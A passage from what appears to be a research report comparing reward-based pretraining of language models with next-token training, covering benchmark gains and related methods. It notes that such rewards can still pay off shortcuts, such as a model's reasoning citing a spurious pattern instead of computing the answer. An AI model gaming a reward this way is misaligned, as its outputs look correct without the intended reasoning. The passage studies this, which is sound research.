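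Reward training on a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web text raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after next-token training on the same text. After all the models went through the same later supervised and reward stages, the lead over further next-token training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. In a separate comparison, the method also beat next-token training on 35 times as much text, which used about the same amount of computation. These are standard benchmarks, so they don't show whether the model relied less on spurious links.

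Neither method removes the incentives behind the shortcuts in this report. Both give the model the true earlier text, so in the path-star task the one-edge lookup would still earn the reward on later nodes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' reward also works like the truncation test, except that it measures how much a thought, rather than the distant text, improves the prediction. Like the test, it doesn't measure why the prediction improves. A thought that makes "12" more likely on a B sheet earns the same reward whether it adds 7 and 5 or states that B sheets end in 12.

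Rewarding longer predictions removes part of this help, because the model has to write each passage without seeing its true beginning. But the text before the passage can still contain a misleading header. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts a whole phrase, sentence or reasoning step, and a second model judges whether the prediction matches the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also uses a judge to score a model's outputs during continued pretraining.

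Song and colleagues combined next-token training with training by reward in a 124-million-parameter model. They trained it from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text, added worked puzzle solutions in the last part of pretraining, and kept training on both kinds of text during the reward stage. The model solved reasoning puzzles more accurately than one trained in the usual separate stages with the same total computation. Some test puzzles were larger than any in training, which makes the design better suited than most to studying out-of-distribution reasoning. But both schedules began with next-token training, so the comparison doesn't test whether reward could replace it.
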